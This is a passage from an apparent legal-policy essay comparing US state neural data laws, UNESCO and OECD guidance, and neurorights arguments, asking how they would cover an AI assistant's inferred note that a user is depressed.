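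Colorado's privacy act requires a company to get consent before it processes sensitive data. The 2024 act adds "biological data" to that category, including neural data, which is information that comes from measuring the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) or the peripheral nervous system (the nerves in the rest of the body) and that a device can process. But biological data includes only data that someone uses, or intends to use, "for identification purposes", so the act covers neural data only when it meets that condition.

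Fortune (2024) reported that the neural provision does not protect brain data collected to infer emotions. On this reading, a headset company could estimate its customers' moods from their brainwaves and use the estimates to sell advertising without needing consent under the provision, because it identifies customers from their accounts rather than their brain data.

The act offers some support for a wider reading. Its findings describe every brain as unique and say that neural data "always contains" information that may link it to a person, which suggests that the legislators thought all neural data belonged in the category. But the definition depends on whether a company uses the data to identify someone, not on whether it could. The narrower reading fits the words better, and a drafter who borrows Colorado's text should remove the use requirement or state plainly that it does not apply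 to neural data.

Neither reading helps the user of a text-only assistant. Typing involves peripheral nerves, but a keyboard registers which key is pressed and measures nothing about the nerves.

Colorado's older privacy rules are a better fit. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) lists a rule that requires consent for processing "sensitive data inferences", which include conclusions about a person's mental health. For people over 13, a company can skip consent only if, among other conditions, it deletes the inference within 24 hours. A depression note in an assistant's persistent memory would fail that condition, so version A, where the assistant only softens its tone, already seems to need consent in Colorado. If the user withdraws consent, the operator has to delete the data or make it permanently anonymous or inaccessible within a reasonable time. If the user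 has not used the service for 24 months, the operator has to ask again before processing the data further.

These duties apply to organisations that process the personal data of more than 100,000 people a year, or that make money from selling the data of at least 25,000. The large assistants easily meet the first threshold, but a small companion app might not.

### California's express exclusion

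California's governor signed SB 1223 in September 2024. The law added neural data to the "sensitive personal information" in the state's consumer privacy act, according to Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024). It defines neural data as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system that is "not inferred from nonneural information". In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (2024), staff recommended supporting the bill. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups as opponents.

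California's definition of neural data excludes information inferred from nonneural information. Even if a text-only assistant could predict a user's brain activity from their messages, the prediction would not be neural data in California. Neither would a stress score that a watch calculates from the wearer's pulse.

For data that does qualify, California gives users less control than Colorado. A company may collect it without asking first, and consumers then have a right to limit its use to what they would reasonably expect from the service. Spivack and Victory say that California's extra protection applies only when a company collects or processes the information to infer someone's characteristics. So a company that reads moods from brainwaves is subject to the extra protection in California but, on the narrow reading, not in Colorado, while the opposite is true of a company that uses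 brainwaves as a password.

The exclusion applies only to the neural category, as Horiuchi points out, and other parts of the privacy act still apply to what an assistant infers. Under the act, conclusions that a business draws to profile someone's psychological trends, attitudes or abilities are personal information, so a user in California could ask an operator to disclose the depression note.

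### Montana's strict duties and the firms they miss

The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising the Genetic Information Privacy Act* (2025), in force since October 2025, extends a law on genetic testing to "neurotechnology data" from central or peripheral nerves. Its duties are the most detailed of the state acts. A company needs express consent to collect the data, separate express consent to transfer it to a named third party, and express consent to sell it or use it for marketing. It also needs express consent to give the data to the person's employer or to a health, life or long-term care insurer. Government bodies generally need a search warrant, or an investigative subpoena issued by a court on a finding of probable cause, to obtain search results from a consumer neurotechnology database.

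These provisions are aimed at recipients like the employer in version B, but they don't cover data like the depression note. The act excludes "nonneural information", meaning the downstream physical effects of neural activity, and gives pupil dilation, breathing rate and motor activity, which includes typing, as examples. A court is also unlikely to accept that the phone is itself a neurotechnology. The act defines the term to include devices capable of "altering the response" of a person's nervous system to its environment, but read literally, that would cover any screen that can affect a viewer's mood. Even if a court accepted the argument, the exclusion of nonneural information would still defeat the claim.

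The act may not reach many headset makers either. Its duties apply to an "entity", which is still defined as an organisation that sells genetic tests directly to consumers or that collects, uses or analyses genetic data. A company that sells brainwave headsets and never handles DNA does not meet that definition, although the stated purpose of the amendments was to regulate such companies. The definitions of "express consent" and "processor" also refer only to genetic data. Anyone adding a new kind of data to an existing statute should check who the statute applies to as well as what it protects.

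### Connecticut's health data route

Connecticut's Public Act No. 25-113 (2025) amended the state's general privacy act. Most of the changes took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *Connecticut Dramatically Expands Its Data Privacy Act*. The 2025 act defines neural data as any information generated by measuring the activity of the central nervous system, which leaves out peripheral nerves. Neural data counts as sensitive, so companies generally need consent to process it. They also need consent to sell it, and they must document a data protection assessment for each activity that uses it.

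The same act made a change that matters more for assistants. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year* (2026), "consumer health data" now includes any personal data used to identify a person's physical or mental health condition, diagnosis or status. The data need not come from a device or a doctor. An assistant that reads a user's late-night messages and cancelled plans and records "probably depressed" is using personal data to identify a mental health condition. "Status" may also cover a low mood that no clinician would diagnose, depending on how the attorney general and the courts read it.

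Connecticut's act can cover small operators. It applies to businesses that handle the data of at least 35,000 consumers, and to any business that controls sensitive data, which includes consumer health data. A companion app that records the moods of a few thousand users could therefore come under the act.

Here are the definitions side by side. The third column concerns only the neural category, except where it names another route.

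| Law | Which nerves | Conclusions drawn from text | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, Law 21.383 | Brain activity and information from it | Not mentioned | Left to other legislation |
| Colorado, HB 24-1058 | Central and peripheral | Outside; older rules cover sensitive inferences | Consent before processing |
| California, SB 1223 | Central and peripheral | Expressly excluded | No prior consent; right to limit use |
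| Montana, SB 163 | Central and peripheral | Outside, as non-neural information | Express consent, with separate consent for transfers |
| Connecticut, SB 1295 | Central only | Outside; may be consumer health data | Consent to process and to sell |

Solove (2026) objects in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that many of these definitions are too narrow.

### The laws of 2026 and the federal MIND Act

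Vermont passed two laws in 2026. The governor approved one of them, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026), in May. The law firm Downs Rachlin Martin's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI* describes the act as a statement of neurological rights that includes neural data privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised neurotechnological interventions. A user of an AI assistant would invoke freedom of thought, because it is the only one of the three that does not obviously depend on a device. The user would still have to show that a broad statement of rights binds a private company, and the rest of the act is about AI in health care and human services.

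Vermont's second law is a general privacy act that takes effect in January 2028. According to the law firm Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), it defines neural data in the same words as Connecticut's law, covers companies that process such data from as few as 3,000 consumers, and has no revenue threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* adds that only the attorney general can enforce it, and describes heightened protections for consumer health data. Those protections are again more likely than the neural data rules to cover an assistant's notes.

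Delaware's law is the most useful state law for regulating assistants. The governor signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, it requires opt-in consent for neural data. An inference from ordinary data also counts as sensitive if a company uses it to place someone in a protected category, such as having a mental health condition. The depression note would therefore need consent even though it was inferred from ordinary text. Consumer Reports adds that the law bans the sale of sensitive data unless the sale is strictly necessary for the product the person asked for. An operator could hardly claim that selling the note to the user's employer was necessary.

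Delaware's approach depends on its list of categories, and many facts about a mind are not on any such list. The assistant might conclude that the user is lonely, easily flattered or about to resign, none of which is a health condition, a religion or an immigration status. The employer in version B might pay more for a list of people about to resign than for a list of people who are depressed, and the inference rule would not stop the operator from compiling the first list.

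More states have considered bills. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes proposals from early that year to regulate how insurers, employers and neurotechnology companies in Illinois, and data brokers in New York, handle neural data.

Congress has passed no comparable law. In September 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to study how companies use neural data and related signals that can reveal mental states, such as voice and eye movements. The FTC would report its findings and recommend rules, but the bill itself would give users no new rights.

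For now, as Antonopoulos explained in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (November 2026), federal protection depends on general powers such as the FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC applies the tests for unfairness and deception case by case, but they do not depend on the source of the data, so an operator that lied about what its assistant inferred from chats would be as exposed to FTC action as a headset company that lied about brainwaves.

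### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. The Recommendation reaches further than any of the statutes, and it binds nobody. Horiuchi's account of the adopted text identifies four paragraphs that matter for assistants:

- Paragraph 17 calls for the Recommendation's principles to apply consistently to neural data, indirect neural data and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states.
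- Paragraph 83 recommends flexible rules in tiers that correspond to risk.
- Paragraphs 85 and 86 ask states to consider treating all three kinds of data as sensitive personal data. They also address companies that make access to a service conditional on such data, share it without a proper legal basis or explicit opt-in, or use it for targeted advertising without prior free and informed consent.

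Under a national law that followed these paragraphs closely, the source of the depression note would not matter. In version B, the employee knows that the employer has the note, but that does not amount to opting in. In version C, the operator times its subscription appeals to the user's low moods without telling them, which is very close to targeted advertising without informed consent. Version A would probably be legal if the operator treated the note as sensitive data and met the state's safeguards.

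It is less certain that the drafters had chatbots in mind. A UNESCO brochure on the Recommendation gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples of the wider data, all bodily signals that a watch or a pair of glasses might collect. A government that wanted to leave assistants alone could argue that the Recommendation is about neurotechnology and that paragraph 17 only stops companies from swapping a brainwave sensor for a pulse sensor to get around it.

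The wording of paragraph 17 is broader than its examples. Text is non-neural data, and people infer mental states from it. If the reason for the paragraph is that an inference can expose someone's mind whatever sensor is used, that reason also applies when there is no sensor. The better reading therefore includes text, but a drafter who relies on it should expect others to dispute it and would do well to mention text expressly in the national rule.

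Some of the Recommendation's specific proposals are narrower than its general principles. According to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, they would ban using neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes, restrict its use for "nudging", and ban marketing to people through neurotechnology while they sleep. At least as the blog describes them, these proposals would not cover a text-only assistant, so only the general principles would apply to it.

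Although the Recommendation is non-binding, Inside Privacy expects that legislators may use it as a starting point and that lawyers may cite it when they enforce existing privacy law. It adds that UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act. But Horiuchi notes that the 2025 text does not specify which companies owe which duties, and it provides no remedies. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* argues that the Recommendation relies heavily on informed consent, which works poorly when software produces probable guesses about people's minds that they may not understand or control. The same problem arises whenever an AI assistant updates its notes about a user.

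### The OECD paper and the EU ethics group

In October 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a paper on governing neurodata. According to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, it draws on a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. The firms generally sort their data into four categories, one of which is "inferred data", such as a model's conclusion about someone's emotions from their brain activity. Such a conclusion is the neural counterpart of the depression note. Since companies already keep these conclusions apart from raw recordings, a rule that treats the two differently would not require them to sort their data in a new way.

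The firms reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, called this the most interesting finding and recommended protecting neural data, and any inferences from it, as sensitive from the start. His recommendation would not cover inferences from text. The paper's sample is also small, at sixteen firms, and all of them make neurotechnology, so it is little guide to how assistant operators organise their data.

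The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement in September. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* sets out the group's view that governments should look beyond protecting individuals' data to whole "neuro-AI infrastructures", meaning the devices, models, cloud services and business practices that turn brain signals into AI products. The group compares the potential of these infrastructures to that of large language models, which draw on and shape their users' language, thoughts, emotions and preferences.

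The group holds that neuro-AI differs fundamentally from conventional digital systems because it can potentially infer hidden mental states, adapt as it interacts, personalise influence and shape thinking through continuous feedback. An assistant with persistent memory can attempt all four through text alone, though researchers have so far measured only limited accuracy and modest effects. The argument therefore supports regulating more than data, but not limiting regulation to systems that read the brain.

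### When an assistant is connected to the brain

Neural data laws plainly matter when an assistant receives its input from a device that reads the nervous system. The most advanced examples are speech brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity related to speech into text or a synthetic voice for people who can no longer speak, for instance after a brainstem stroke. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, review how they work. A typical system goes through four steps:

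1. Electrodes in or on the brain record activity, often from areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx.
2. A decoder estimates which sounds or words the activity could correspond to.
3. A language model adjusts the estimates according to which words are likely in ordinary language.
4. The system displays or speaks the result. The user sees it and adapts, and their brain activity changes in response.

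The third step means that the output is partly a guess about language. In simplified form, the system picks the words with the highest score, where:

score = (how well the words fit the brain signal) × (how likely the words are in ordinary language)

Suppose a patient tries to say "I feel sad". The brain signal fits "sad" better than "bad", by 0.6 to 0.4, but the language model rates "bad" as three times as likely in that sentence. "Sad" scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and "bad" scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the screen shows "I feel bad". Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that language models can outweigh the neural evidence in this way, especially when a system decodes words or meanings instead of speech movements.

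If the system then passes the sentence to an assistant, a neural data law has to address three kinds of information. The recordings are neural data under all the state definitions because they come from the brain.

The decoded sentence is harder to classify. In Connecticut and Vermont it is probably neural data too, because their definitions cover any information generated by measuring the central nervous system. In California, an operator could argue that the language model inferred part of the sentence from non-neural information, the statistics of ordinary text. That argument should fail when the sentence comes mostly from the neural signal, because there would be no sentence without the measurement, but it becomes stronger as the language model contributes more.

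The assistant's note about the sentence is the hardest of the three. If the assistant reads a hundred decoded messages along with the user's mail and records that the user is probably depressed, the note draws on both neural and non-neural sources, a mixture the state definitions do not clearly cover. The note could also affect later decoding. If an operator let the assistant's memory inform the language model, the system would give more weight to gloomy words for a user marked as depressed, print more of them, and then treat them as confirmation.

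Unlike typing, a brain interface may also output words that the user did not mean to communicate. Khajehnejad and colleagues want developers to build in safeguards against this unintended decoding. An assistant that can send messages or buy things might act on those words before the user could stop it. This is a good reason to keep some duties specific to neural devices, such as a confirmation step before the assistant acts, even in a law that otherwise ignores the source of the data.

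In practice, the neural statutes will mostly apply to consumer wearables, because existing health privacy law takes priority for many patients. Vermont's act, for example, exempts health information that HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, already protects. A healthy person who pairs a brainwave headset with an assistant would have fairly clear protection for the recordings in California and Connecticut. In Colorado, protection would depend on whether the company used the recordings to identify people, and in Montana on whether the company also handled genetic data.

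The laws' coverage of wristbands is less certain. Since 2025 Meta has sold smart glasses with its AI assistant and a wristband that senses electrical activity in the wrist muscles, so the wearer can give commands with small finger movements. The nerves that drive those muscles are peripheral, so Connecticut's definition leaves the signals out. Colorado and California include peripheral nerves, but a company could argue that the band measures muscle activity, not nerve activity. Montana excludes motor activity, which seems to favour the company. If the wearer used the band to write "I can't sleep" to the assistant, the wrist signal might be neural data in California, but the same words typed on a phone would not be.

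## A new right or existing law

Some users already have protection against the depression note, mostly under health and privacy provisions that were not written with assistants in mind. A country that wants to protect its people better has three legal options. It can create a new right in its constitution or in a human rights treaty. Its courts can read an existing right, such as privacy, as covering conclusions about a person's mind. Or its legislature can pass a statute that gives operators specific duties. A country can combine these, so the dispute over neurorights is mostly about whether a new right would add anything to the other two.

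### The case for new rights

Ienca and Andorno argue that human rights have always developed in response to recurring threats, and their best example is genetics. UNESCO's member states adopted declarations on the human genome in 1997 and on genetic data in 2003. In them, states adapted old rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and recognised a new one, the right not to know one's own genetic information. Someone whose parent had an incurable inherited disease can refuse to learn whether they will get it too. Ienca and Andorno expect neurotechnology to change human rights law in a similar way.

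Yuste's campaign adds that the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could scarcely have imagined neurotechnology or AI in 1948. Farahany would use cognitive liberty to update several older rights together. Combined, the strongest case for new rights has four steps:

1. Control over one's own mind is the basis of every other freedom. Freedom to speak or vote is worth little to someone whose thinking another person controls.
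2. Technology now threatens that control, and people cannot protect themselves from it.
3. Existing rights were not written for this threat, and courts adapt them slowly.
4. States should therefore name the interest and protect it directly.

Step 1 applies to assistants as well as to brain scanners, because controlling one's mind has the same value whichever device threatens it. Step 2 is only partly true of assistants. Far more people use them than use headsets, and users cannot filter conclusions they don't know the software is drawing. But users choose what to type, and the best published test of inferring depression from chat histories did little better than chance.

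Step 3 is the weakest. Typed messages are correspondence and personal data, which the law protected long before brainwave headsets were sold. The comparison with genetics is also looser here, since a declaration on genetic data can define its subject by the biological sample, while an assistant may draw conclusions from anything a user types or shares. The right not to know still applies, however. A user may not want to hear that software has inferred that they are depressed, and a right to request the note does not help someone who would rather not see it.

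### Rights inflation and the charge of duplication

"Rights inflation" is the tendency to call everything desirable a human right, which weakens the term. Ienca and Andorno expected the objection that their four proposed rights would add to it, and they answered with published tests for new rights. The international lawyer Philip Alston's test requires a proposed right to reflect a fundamentally important value, fit existing human rights law without merely repeating it, be capable of winning very wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable rights and duties. Ienca and Andorno concluded that their four rights pass.

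In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) applied the same test to Yuste's five rights and found that none passed. A right to personal identity is too vague, because identity can mean being the same person over time, having a certain character or belonging to a group. A right to free will, which the campaign explains as "ultimate control" over one's decisions, would require judges to settle a question philosophers have disputed for centuries. Mental privacy is precise enough, but Bublitz considers it redundant. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, in the 1890 article that launched the modern right to privacy, already wrote that the law lets people decide how much of their "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" to communicate.

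Bublitz also rejects the argument that human rights written in 1948 cannot cover new technology. Drafters keep human rights general so that they will cover unforeseen cases, and courts and treaty bodies have been extending them ever since. This is a good answer to that argument, but a weaker one to the complaint that courts take a long time to extend rights.

Overlap with existing rights does not by itself rule out a separate right to mental privacy. Bublitz accepts that splitting a right off from its parent can be useful if there are compelling reasons, and the EU has done this with data protection. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Article 8 also gives people a right to see the data that others hold about them and to have it corrected, which Article 7 does not mention. A person whom an assistant has wrongly marked as depressed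 needs that right. A separate right to mental privacy could be justified in the same way if it came with specific entitlements, but the version Bublitz criticised was mainly a call to keep neural data private and regulate its sale.

Supporters can reply to the charge of vagueness that "private life" was also vague until courts worked out its meaning. But Bublitz objects that some neurorights are unclear at their core as well as at the edges. This seems right about free will but is less convincing about a narrower right against manipulation, which has at least one fairly clear case in the secretly timed sales appeals of version C. Bublitz is open to such a right but wants a theory of manipulation first, because people influence each other all the time and the law has to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence.

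New rights also have drawbacks, since they limit what elected legislatures can do. Bublitz gives the examples of hindering research and criminal investigations. A legislature might also want companion apps to check for signs that a user is suicidal. A constitutional right against any inference about a person's mental state could prevent this, and changing a constitution is much harder than amending a statute.

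It is hard to say how much weight rights inflation itself deserves. Bublitz reports that many scholars fear more rights will mean weaker rights, but gives no measure of whether this has happened. Bublitz also admits that Jeremy Bentham's attack on the French declaration of 1789, the source of the phrase "nonsense upon stilts", has aged badly and that this criticism of neurorights might too. The fear is a fair reason to make supporters prove the need for each right, but it does not show that no new rights are needed.

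### How far existing rights already reach

European law provides much of the same protection. Blasi Casagran writes in *Neurotechnology and Human Rights in Europe* that the European Court of Human Rights reads the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention as including a person's psychological integrity. In *Bensaid v the United Kingdom*, the Court treated mental health as a crucial part of private life. The EU Charter explicitly protects mental integrity, and both the Charter and the Convention protect freedom of thought. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, so an employer in version B who let software reject people for promotion would have to justify it.

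The UN Human Rights Committee holds that freedom of expression includes a freedom not to express one's opinion. A lawyer could argue that software takes that choice away when it works out a user's unstated views and passes them on. Courts have hardly developed this argument, so users cannot yet rely on it for protection.

Blasi Casagran thinks these rights leave gaps, partly because the European court has never decided a case about intercepted brain data. The GDPR's drafters were not thinking of devices that capture moods in real time, and the regulation does not cover truly anonymous data. Blasi Casagran therefore recommends both reinterpreting existing rights and explicitly recognizing cognitive liberty and mental privacy. The gaps are smaller for a text-only assistant. The depression note is personal data because it is attached to a named account, and it probably also falls into the GDPR's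 specially protected category because it concerns the user's health.

A right that allows exceptions, such as privacy, may protect more of what an assistant holds than freedom of thought, which protects people's inner thoughts without exception. That absolute protection is appealing, and Tech Policy Press' *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough*, whose author prepared a brief for the court in Chile's headset case, calls for strengthening freedom of thought. But judges will hesitate to put an assistant's notes beyond the reach of any court order, and may define "thought" so narrowly that the notes fall outside it.

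Even if existing rights are read more broadly, new legislation will usually still be needed, because human rights treaties bind states and the operators of AI assistants are companies. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to pass laws against invasions of privacy by private parties as well as by officials.

### The friend's guess

A definition of mental privacy can be too broad or too narrow. If it protects people against every inference about their mental states, a friend who notices that someone has stopped going out and guesses that they are depressed violates their rights. If it covers only readings from the brain, neither the friend nor an operator whose AI assistant draws the same conclusion from eighteen months of messages violates the right.

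Those who prefer the narrow definition usually argue that brain data is different because it reveals more, people cannot control it, and nobody knows what others may later infer from it. Susser and Cabrera (2023), in *Brain Data in Context*, reply that all three are true of online tracking. Advertisers also look for hidden preferences, much online behaviour is habitual and unconscious, and a harmless item of data can become revealing when a company combines it with others. According to leaked documents, Facebook had tools that could infer from teenagers' activity when they felt anxious or overwhelmed. Brain data is also less direct than it sounds, because software has to filter it and someone has to interpret it before it reveals anything about a mind.

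Susser and Cabrera conclude that brain data does not need its own privacy right, at least for now, and that campaigning for one could weaken the effort to improve privacy law in general. Supporters can answer that better sensors would justify one, and speech implants that may output words their users never meant to communicate are a step toward such sensors. Supporters can also consistently argue that the new right should cover only brain data, leaving assistants to ordinary data protection law. The conclusion "probably depressed" would then have constitutional protection if it came from a headset but not if it came from chats, though either could lose the person a promotion.

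People who prefer the broad definition need a way to exempt the friend. The obvious choice is to limit the right to inferences made with technology, but this does not work well alone. It would still cover a worried friend who pastes someone's messages into an assistant and asks whether they sound depressed, which few people would call a violation of human rights. It would also miss a manager who reads an employee's mail, makes the same guess without any software and denies the employee a promotion.

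Susser and Cabrera suggest a better approach, though they offer it as an alternative to new rights. They use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy means that information flows in the way people expect in a given setting. The theory describes a flow by who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. When a new technology changes any of these, people applying the theory consider whether the change damages the purpose of the setting.

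The friend who guesses has not passed anything on, so the flow is unchanged. If the friend tells the employer, the information has a new recipient and the friend has broken a confidence. The three versions of the depression note come out differently too:

- In version A the kind of information changes, from what the user said to what the software concluded. The purpose of using an assistant is to get help, and a gentler tone may serve it, so the note is probably acceptable unless the user objects.
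- In version B the employer is a new recipient. People who expect this will stop being frank with their assistants, which makes the assistants less useful to them.
- In version C nobody new receives the note, but the terms have changed, because the user shared information to get help and the operator uses it to sell.

This matches what most people would probably think about the three versions, and it does not depend on whether the information came from a brain. The theory's weakness is that it relies on settled expectations. Susser and Cabrera acknowledge that it cannot resolve real disagreements about privacy, and that no norms yet exist for brain data. Norms for assistants are not settled either. A user may think of an assistant as a confidant while the operator thinks of it as a shop, where it is normal to use what customers reveal to sell them things. A legislature can settle that disagreement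 by requiring operators to treat what they learn as a confidant would. That would be a duty on a particular group of companies, which a right to mental privacy alone does not create.

### Different interests, different legal forms

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers use the word "right" for several different things. His distinctions are useful for assistants:

- A *claim* means that someone else has a duty. If the user has a claim against disclosure, the operator must not send the note to the employer.
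- A *privilege* means that a person may do something and owes nobody a duty not to. An adult may talk to an AI companion all evening, but this alone does not oblige the operator to keep the companion running.
- A *power* means that a person can change someone's legal position. A user who withdraws consent ends the operator's permission to process their data.
- An *immunity* means that others cannot change the holder's legal position. If a constitution protects thought absolutely, the legislature cannot make an opinion a crime.

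Hohfeld's scheme also supports an objection to mental integrity and cognitive liberty as legal rights. If they were claims, everyone would have a duty not to interfere with others' thinking. A teacher who corrects a student's logic would breach that duty, and so would a passenger who tells someone they are waiting for the wrong bus. On this argument, the two rights can only be privileges. People may think what they like, others may try to change their minds, and the law offers no remedy when they succeed. It would follow that lawmakers should regulate data but not influence on people's thinking.

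The objection defeats a claim against all influence, but not a claim against particular methods. The law already draws this kind of line for the body, since people can sue over a punch but not over being jostled on a crowded train. In *The Right to Mental Integrity*, Cassinadri (2025) tries to draw a similar line for the mind. Cassinadri's definition drops the 2017 requirement that someone manipulate neural signals. It covers nonconsensual interference that bypasses a person's reasoning and causes mental harm. Interference that bypasses reasoning without causing such harm can still breach cognitive liberty.

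Cassinadri's definition can apply to an assistant, but it leaves out much. The AI that out-argued champion debaters arguably did not bypass its listeners' reasoning, since they considered its claims, true or false, and were persuaded. In version C, the operator could say that the user read the offer and decided to accept it, and that losing the price of a subscription is not mental harm. Cassinadri also concedes that nobody has found a clear threshold for how serious an interference has to be. Wearing a perfume that slightly lifts other people's moods bypasses their reasoning, but it should obviously be legal. One proposal considers how many mental states an interference affects, how central they are, and how large and lasting the change is, but critics doubt that anyone could apply it. A legislature can avoid part of the problem by banning specific practices, such as timing sales to a user's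 low moods.

### What a right adds and what it leaves out

The legal forms differ most in whom they bind and in how much detail they contain.

| Form | Whom it binds | What it offers the employee in version B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New constitutional or human right | The state, and in some countries companies | Grounds to sue, or to demand legislation | Vague until courts or legislators fill it in |
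| New reading of an existing right | The same | The same, without an amendment | Needs the right case to reach a willing court |
| Ordinary statute | Operators and employers | A ban on disclosure, with a stated remedy | A later legislature can repeal it |

Chile's reform gives each side some support. Blasi Casagran takes it as proof that a country can adapt its constitution to neurotechnology. But the Supreme Court based its headset ruling on psychological integrity and privacy, which Chile's constitution already protected before 2021. Bublitz had asked which real case would be decided differently if states adopted the new rights, and the headset case is not clearly one. The amendment may have helped by making the judges more willing to find a violation, but it did not specify how long companies may keep brain data or what they may infer from it.

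A constitutional right binds the state, including future legislatures. Privacy statutes often exempt public bodies, so a constitutional right might be the only limit on a benefits office that made claimants talk to an assistant and kept notes on their honesty. A right can also guide courts when a statute is unclear, for instance on whether a low mood counts as a health "status" under Connecticut law. And if an operator claims that a statute violates its freedom of speech or freedom to do business, a judge can weigh the user's constitutional right against the operator's.

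A right leaves out most of what an operator needs to know to comply, including who owes which duty, how confident an inference must be before anyone may act on it, and what a user gets when something goes wrong. Radsch points out that AI agents and chatbots have no duty of loyalty to the people who use them, and recognising cognitive liberty would not by itself create one. Human rights also need enforcement, and Susser and Cabrera note that states often report on their own compliance and have little reason to build strong checks. Even Tech Policy Press' *Habeas Cogitationem*, which favours updating existing rights, asks whether this is enough and proposes a special court order to enforce freedom of thought.

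For a text-only assistant, an ordinary statute is the better place to start, because the operator is a company, the information is already personal data, and what the law lacks is duties and remedies. The case for a new constitutional right is stronger where the main threat is the state, or where the constitution does not protect privacy explicitly. The US Constitution does not, but it is also one of the hardest to amend. A legislature can get part of the benefit more easily by stating in the statute that its purpose is to protect privacy and freedom of thought, which gives judges a reason to read unclear definitions in the user's favour.

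## Deciding which systems the rule covers

A drafter who has settled on an ordinary statute must still decide what triggers it. A source trigger depends on where the data came from, such as a sensor that measures nerve activity. It never applies in the example, because the assistant worked from text. An inference trigger depends on what software infers about a person, so it applies as soon as the assistant writes the depression note. A use trigger depends on what someone does with the inference, so it applies only if the employer consults the note when deciding on a promotion or the operator uses it to time a sales appeal.

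### Where the data came from

Many countries regulate genetic data separately from other health information, and people who want separate rules for neural data often point to this. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* makes the comparison and defends "neuro-exceptionalism", the view that brain data needs its own laws. It considers general privacy law insufficient but does not call for a new human right. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, also argue that protecting a person's mental activity raises problems beyond those of ordinary data protection. They expect consumer devices to bring neural data into workplaces and courtrooms, where it could threaten the right against self-incrimination.

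A source trigger is easy to apply because a company knows whether its product contains a sensor that measures nerve activity, and anyone who takes the product apart can find out. The trigger also follows a difference in how intrusive systems are. An implant requires surgery, cannot be taken off at night, and may stimulate the brain as well as record from it. Horiuchi would not rely on this trigger alone, but adds that it keeps the law from covering the impressions people form of one another in ordinary life.

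The main weakness of a neural data law is that companies can avoid it. Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score marking a job applicant as emotionally unstable. In one version the vendor calculates the score from a headset's recordings, and in the other from the applicant's writing and old posts. The accuracy, the employer and the hiring decision are the same, but the law covers only the headset version. Nobody has shown that vendors switch to text to escape such laws, and Horiuchi presents it only as a possibility. Still, switching would cost vendors little, because applicants have already written the text and don't have to be persuaded to wear a headset.

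The definitions are also less clear in practice than the idea behind them. In *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, Victory (2025) counted four US states with neural data laws by the middle of that year, each with its own definition. More states have added theirs since, and the Spanish government reports that in 2025 the region of Cantabria introduced Europe's first bill to explicitly protect neurodata. Solove criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nerves, but thinks that even with a good definition, neural data rules are necessary but "far from sufficient" to protect the privacy of the mind, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data.

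### Data from the rest of the body

A drafter can keep a rule that depends on the source of the data but extend it to more sources. In *Beyond neural data*, Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) propose a category called "cognitive biometrics", which covers neural data and other physiological and behavioural data from which someone can infer a person's thoughts, feelings or intentions. Eye tracking can show what holds a person's attention, for instance, and heart rate can show how aroused they are. Magee and colleagues object that laws limited to neural data single out one kind of sensor and miss others that carry comparable risks.

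A review covered the privacy policies of seventeen brands of brain-computer interface, virtual or augmented reality headset and fitness wearable. Every brain-interface and fitness company said it collected cognitive biometric data in at least some circumstances. Five of the six headset makers either said so or had policies vague enough to permit it. Sixteen of the seventeen brands reserved the right to collect contextual data such as location or app use, which helps a company work out what a person was reacting to.

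This category suits a smartwatch much better than an assistant. Magee and colleagues mention social media activity as a source of mental privacy risks, but they build their definition around biosensors, devices that monitor the body, and a keyboard is not one. If a user speaks to the assistant and software analyses the tremor in their voice, the recording probably counts, but the same words typed probably do not. A drafter who adopts the term and wants it to cover chat logs should say so in the definition. The choice may soon matter in many US states, because The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech* reports that Farahany chairs a committee of the Uniform Law Commission, which writes model statutes for the states, and is working on a proposal for regulating neural privacy.

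### What software concludes

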